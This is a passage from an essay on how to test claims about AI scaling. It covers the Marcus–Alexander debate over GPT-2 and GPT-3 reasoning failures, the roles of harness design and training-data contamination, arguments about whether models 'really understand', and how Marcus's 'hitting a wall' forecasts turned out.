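A failed run with rising scores can therefore make the claim more probable than before. The last column exaggerates this effect because it treats each rise as independent evidence, when a score that rose at one step is likely to rise at the next for the same reasons. The probabilities are illustrative, and both sides should choose their own before the run, because afterwards a defender can describe almost any result as progress.

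Scores also have to rise fast enough. If a claim requires 85% within three more increases in scale and the best model is at 40%, scores need to rise by an average of 15 points each time. A rise of three points is consistent with the view that a much larger scale would be enough, but it counts against the claim actually made. Base models on ARC-AGI-1 improved this slowly, gaining about two points per tenfold increase.

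All-or-nothing marking can hide steady improvement, as with the ten-token sums, so a flat score on such a test should get a ratio closer to one. Learning itself can also be uneven. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes game-playing programs that were trained on hundreds of levels, learned those levels and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to handle ones they had never seen. Anyone who had stopped at hundreds would have concluded that more training levels did harm.

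*Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests ways to find out why a score has stopped rising. If longer training restores the old rate of improvement, the cause was a temporary bottleneck. If a structurally different model improves faster on the same data, the old design was probably at fault. If researchers have tested a wide enough range of sizes and several well-chosen designs level off at the same point, the problem may be noise or a badly specified task.

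The paper also conjectures that progress across generations of models resembles a staircase, in which a design change makes new parts of a task learnable and scaling then improves performance on them. Establishing this would take matched experiments comparing models before and after such a change. If the conjecture is right, a long flat stretch is a reason to change the design before paying for another tenfold increase in scale.

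## Do critics of scaling protect their claims in the same way?

Some critics hold that no amount of scale will give language models a particular ability. A single model that shows the ability would refute this, whereas no failed run can refute the claim that enough scale will produce it. The critic's claim is therefore easier to refute, provided the critic accepts a model's success as evidence of the ability.

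Duhem's problem applies to successes too. To credit scale with a success, we have to assume that only scale changed, that the model had not already seen the answers, and that a right answer reflects the ability being tested. A critic can protect their claim by denying any one of these. Gary Marcus denied all three in June 2022, in an argument with Scott Alexander about GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed

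In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Marcus gave GPT-2 questions that most children could answer. When he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. He called the model a monumental experiment testing John Locke's view that the mind learns everything from experience, and concluded that "so far it has failed". That August, he and Ernest Davis published similar failures by GPT-3. When they described somebody adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

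Alexander put fifteen of these questions to a later version of GPT-3. By his marking, it correctly answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried questions similar to the GPT-2 ones, and concluded that OpenAI had not simply added Marcus's examples by hand.

The retest is weak evidence about the effect of size. Alexander called the later GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Alexander also reworded some questions the model had got wrong. He reworded one, about where somebody had left their keys, twice before the model answered it correctly.

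The next day, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that models were now more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he thought the test was whether "the general phenomena" persisted, not whether models still failed on "the specific strings". He and Davis had sorted GPT-3's mistakes into six kinds, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he didn't think any model had solved any of them. Davis had also rerun all their questions and found less improvement than Alexander had, and some answers had got worse.

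Marcus is right that a few correct answers are too small a sample to establish that a model reasons well about physical objects. The same limit applies to using a few wrong answers to establish that it reasons badly, especially since he and Davis had designed their questions to be hard and had dropped those that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. If failures on these questions were evidence of a general weakness, later successes on them are some evidence against it.

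The reply also lacks a failure rate. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find "lots" of failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Even a model that gets 99% of such questions right has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 300. People make mistakes too. Alexander reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a five-year-old scored 73% on the questions and GPT-3 scored 63%, a gap of one and a half questions if he used all fifteen.

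Marcus could have made "the general weakness remains" testable by asking other people to write a few hundred new questions of each kind, giving the questions to the model and to ordinary adults, and stating beforehand how large a gap would count as the weakness. He already had a pilot benchmark to build on, and GPT-2 had scored about 20.6% on it. Alexander proposed a comparable standard in his second reply. He gave a 66% probability that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible test.

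### Scale "alone"

When a model succeeds with the help of a new method, critics can say that scale alone was not enough. That qualification is fair, because some believers had claimed that scale alone would be enough. Marcus also used it early. In the June 2022 reply, he called language models inherently weak "on their own", unless developers combined them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols as ordinary software does.

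But a success with a new method doesn't show that the old method would have failed with more compute, so it doesn't support the critic's claim. It doesn't refute the claim either.

Marcus went further in April 2026 in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an article about Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. He denied that scaling had made Claude Code better and credited its "neurosymbolic" design, a combination of neural networks and symbolic rules. He pointed to a large if-then structure in the program around the model (the harness), with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He also counted a model's use of ordinary code as symbolic AI. By that standard, nearly every AI product is neurosymbolic, so hardly any success could count in favour of scale. Defenders who treat every improvement to a harness as scaling have the opposite problem, because they credit scale even with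 gains that came from the harness.

A fair test would run models of several sizes, all built to the same recipe, with one harness (the program surrounding the model), and then run one model with several harnesses. The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 come fairly close. The best score rose steeply while the harness stayed the same, so the harness can't explain that rise. But GPT-6 Astra also did far better with a different harness, and the model's size can't explain that. Marcus is therefore right that the harness can matter a great deal, but other things matter too.

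### Was the answer in the training text?

Marcus also suggested in 2022 that OpenAI might have added specific examples to GPT-3's training set. He wrote that outsiders couldn't check because the company kept the set secret. He later raised the same possibility about the prompts in Alexander's image bet. Models do memorize test questions, so the suspicion is reasonable. It is also testable, because a memorized success should disappear when somebody changes the names, numbers and wording.

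Researchers can test this with questions they have written recently or kept private. An unsolved problem is a stricter test, because it has no published answer to memorize. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

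One such case is enough to refute the claim that models succeed only when they have seen the answer. It is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed on new problems, since people rarely announce that a model failed to solve an open problem. A critic can still reply that the training text contained similar problems with solutions. It probably did, but Knuth has also studied many similar problems. This version of the excuse is testable only if the critic specifies how similar the training problems can be before a success no longer counts.

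### "It doesn't really understand"

In the same 2022 reply, Marcus wrote that the newer models had no real understanding, "just richer parroting of larger corpora". In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples...*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. But he added that even if they all did, it would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He gave this excuse in advance rather than after a success, but it would apply to every future success of this kind.

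It has a sound point behind it, which Alexander accepted. His example was ELIZA, an early chatbot that replied to "Hello" as if a conversation were just beginning, even an hour into one. Programmers could fix that fault, and then the next one somebody complained about, without making ELIZA intelligent. So a model may still lack understanding after every published complaint has been fixed. But a critic who says a model lacks understanding should describe some behaviour that understanding would produce and patching would not.

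One candidate is consistency between defining a concept and using it. We normally expect someone who can explain what a palindrome is to recognize one. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests that ask for definitions but have an incoherent grasp of the same concepts. This is evidence for the critics because the models could have used the concepts consistently.

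Another candidate is robustness to rewording. According to the same paper, Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 models matched or exceeded people on most tests of working out what others think. Shapira and colleagues (2024) found that models did substantially worse on such tests when the questions were reworded to make them harder. A critic who cites that drop as evidence against understanding should count its absence in a later model as evidence for understanding. If the critic refuses, the claim that models don't understand is no longer about what they can do. It might still be true, for instance if understanding requires consciousness, but it would give us no reason to expect the model to fail at anything.

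The five questions for a rescue need a small change here, because critics are explaining away successes instead of failures:

| Question | Scale "alone" | Contamination | No real understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test it separately? | Yes, though training several sizes to one recipe is expensive | Yes, with new or private questions | Only if the critic names a behaviour |
| Did anyone state it beforehand? | Yes, two years before the first reasoning models | Yes, as a general suspicion | Yes, but Pinker's version covers any success |
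| Does it specify which successes it explains? | Only if "new method" has a definition | Yes, those that disappear when the wording changes | Yes for mismatched definitions and uses, otherwise no |
| Does removing the suspected help, at the same size, remove the success? | Partly, since Astra did worse with the plainer harness | Not for Knuth's problem, which had no known answer | There is nothing definite to remove |
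| Does it follow from the theory's own reasons? | Yes, if networks need symbolic rules to reason reliably | Yes, because models memorize text | Yes, because a system can give right answers by shallow means |

Contamination does best, and it is also the easiest to rule out in a particular case.

### Which task, and which number?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked people who were certain that general intelligence would not arrive within a few decades, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" He complained that the experts who dismissed deep learning avoided numerical predictions that could turn out false.

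Marcus has given several answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked him for tasks that GPT-10 would still do badly without new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus repeated an earlier promise to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was "just like GPT-3", only bigger, and could answer subtle questions about whole novels and films. His promise specifies a task but no numerical threshold, and the condition can't be met as written because GPT-3 accepts only text, so a model just like it couldn't watch a film.

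In the same post, he gave less than a 20% chance that scaling the existing kinds of neural network would produce general intelligence with reliable reasoning. He put 90% on the field needing a paradigm shift, against Alexander's 60%, and 80% on symbol manipulation being part of the answer, against Alexander's 34%. He accepted Alexander's bets on both points. Stating odds is a commitment, but the bets can't be settled until most people agree that some system has general intelligence.

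Later in 2022, Marcus tied his claim to a score on a specific task, understanding implied answers such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model scored 80.6%, and he thought that levelling off at around 80% on even one task this important might be "game over for scaling". But the best score at the time wasn't necessarily a limit. He also didn't give a score for people or say what result would count in favour of scaling.

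*What General Intelligence Requires* does better. It predicts that progress in connecting words to the things they describe won't carry over to reasoning about causes. The prediction fails if scores on tests of the two abilities correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models within twelve months. This is a risky prediction because scores on many tests rise together as models improve. But the paper leaves a loophole by allowing researchers to substitute later tests of "comparable difficulty".

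Gwern's challenge applies equally to believers in scaling, and he partly met it. He had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, so GPT-3's result at 175 billion could have disappointed him. But that result tested loss, and he knew of nobody who had forecast GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. His guess about WinoGrande named a task and a model size, but he didn't say he would give up the strong version of the scaling hypothesis if the guess was wrong.

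### Did scaling hit a wall?

Marcus's best-known forecast, his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), is more cautious than its title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and that larger models had started to falter on measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Three months later, he expected "at least a little bit more headroom" for language models.

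Marcus's later descriptions are firmer. In Fortune (2025), he wrote that he "always knew it couldn't last forever". After the NeurIPS conference that December, he wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* about reaching general intelligence by scaling: "I said it would never work. It didn't." He has also told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to general intelligence.

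The essay's forecast that deep learning was close to its limits in reasoning was wrong. Reasoning models, which are still deep learning systems, have since nearly mastered both ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath's hardest problems. "A little bit more headroom" was a large underestimate, however much of the progress came from scale. In early 2025 Marcus conceded that the essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports from web sources, might work.

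He was closer to right about the 2020 recipe. In 2022 he warned that there might not be enough data, two years before Sutskever made the same point at NeurIPS. GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3-mini at mathematics, which also fits his prediction that the field would need another method, although that method was reinforcement learning rather than the symbolic one he favoured.

Marcus also expected larger models to remain unreliable and to generalize poorly, and there is still evidence for this. *What General Intelligence Requires* cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning after pretraining produced large gains on the kinds of task used in training, but that these gains often vanished on other kinds. Gema and colleagues' results with distracting statements also support this. But "unreliable" needs an error rate, as the general weakness did in 2022, or one bad answer from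 any future model will seem to confirm the prediction.

"It didn't" is also too strong. Scaling had not produced general intelligence by December 2025, which counts against anyone who, like Musk, had forecast it by then. But that doesn't refute the open-ended claim, and developers had changed their method instead of scaling the old one until it stopped improving. Marcus took a clearer risk in 2022 by offering to bet Musk $100,000 that there would be no general intelligence by 2029, though Musk did not answer. That forecast covers every method, so if such a system arrives in time, Marcus can't defend it by saying that scale alone didn't produce the system.
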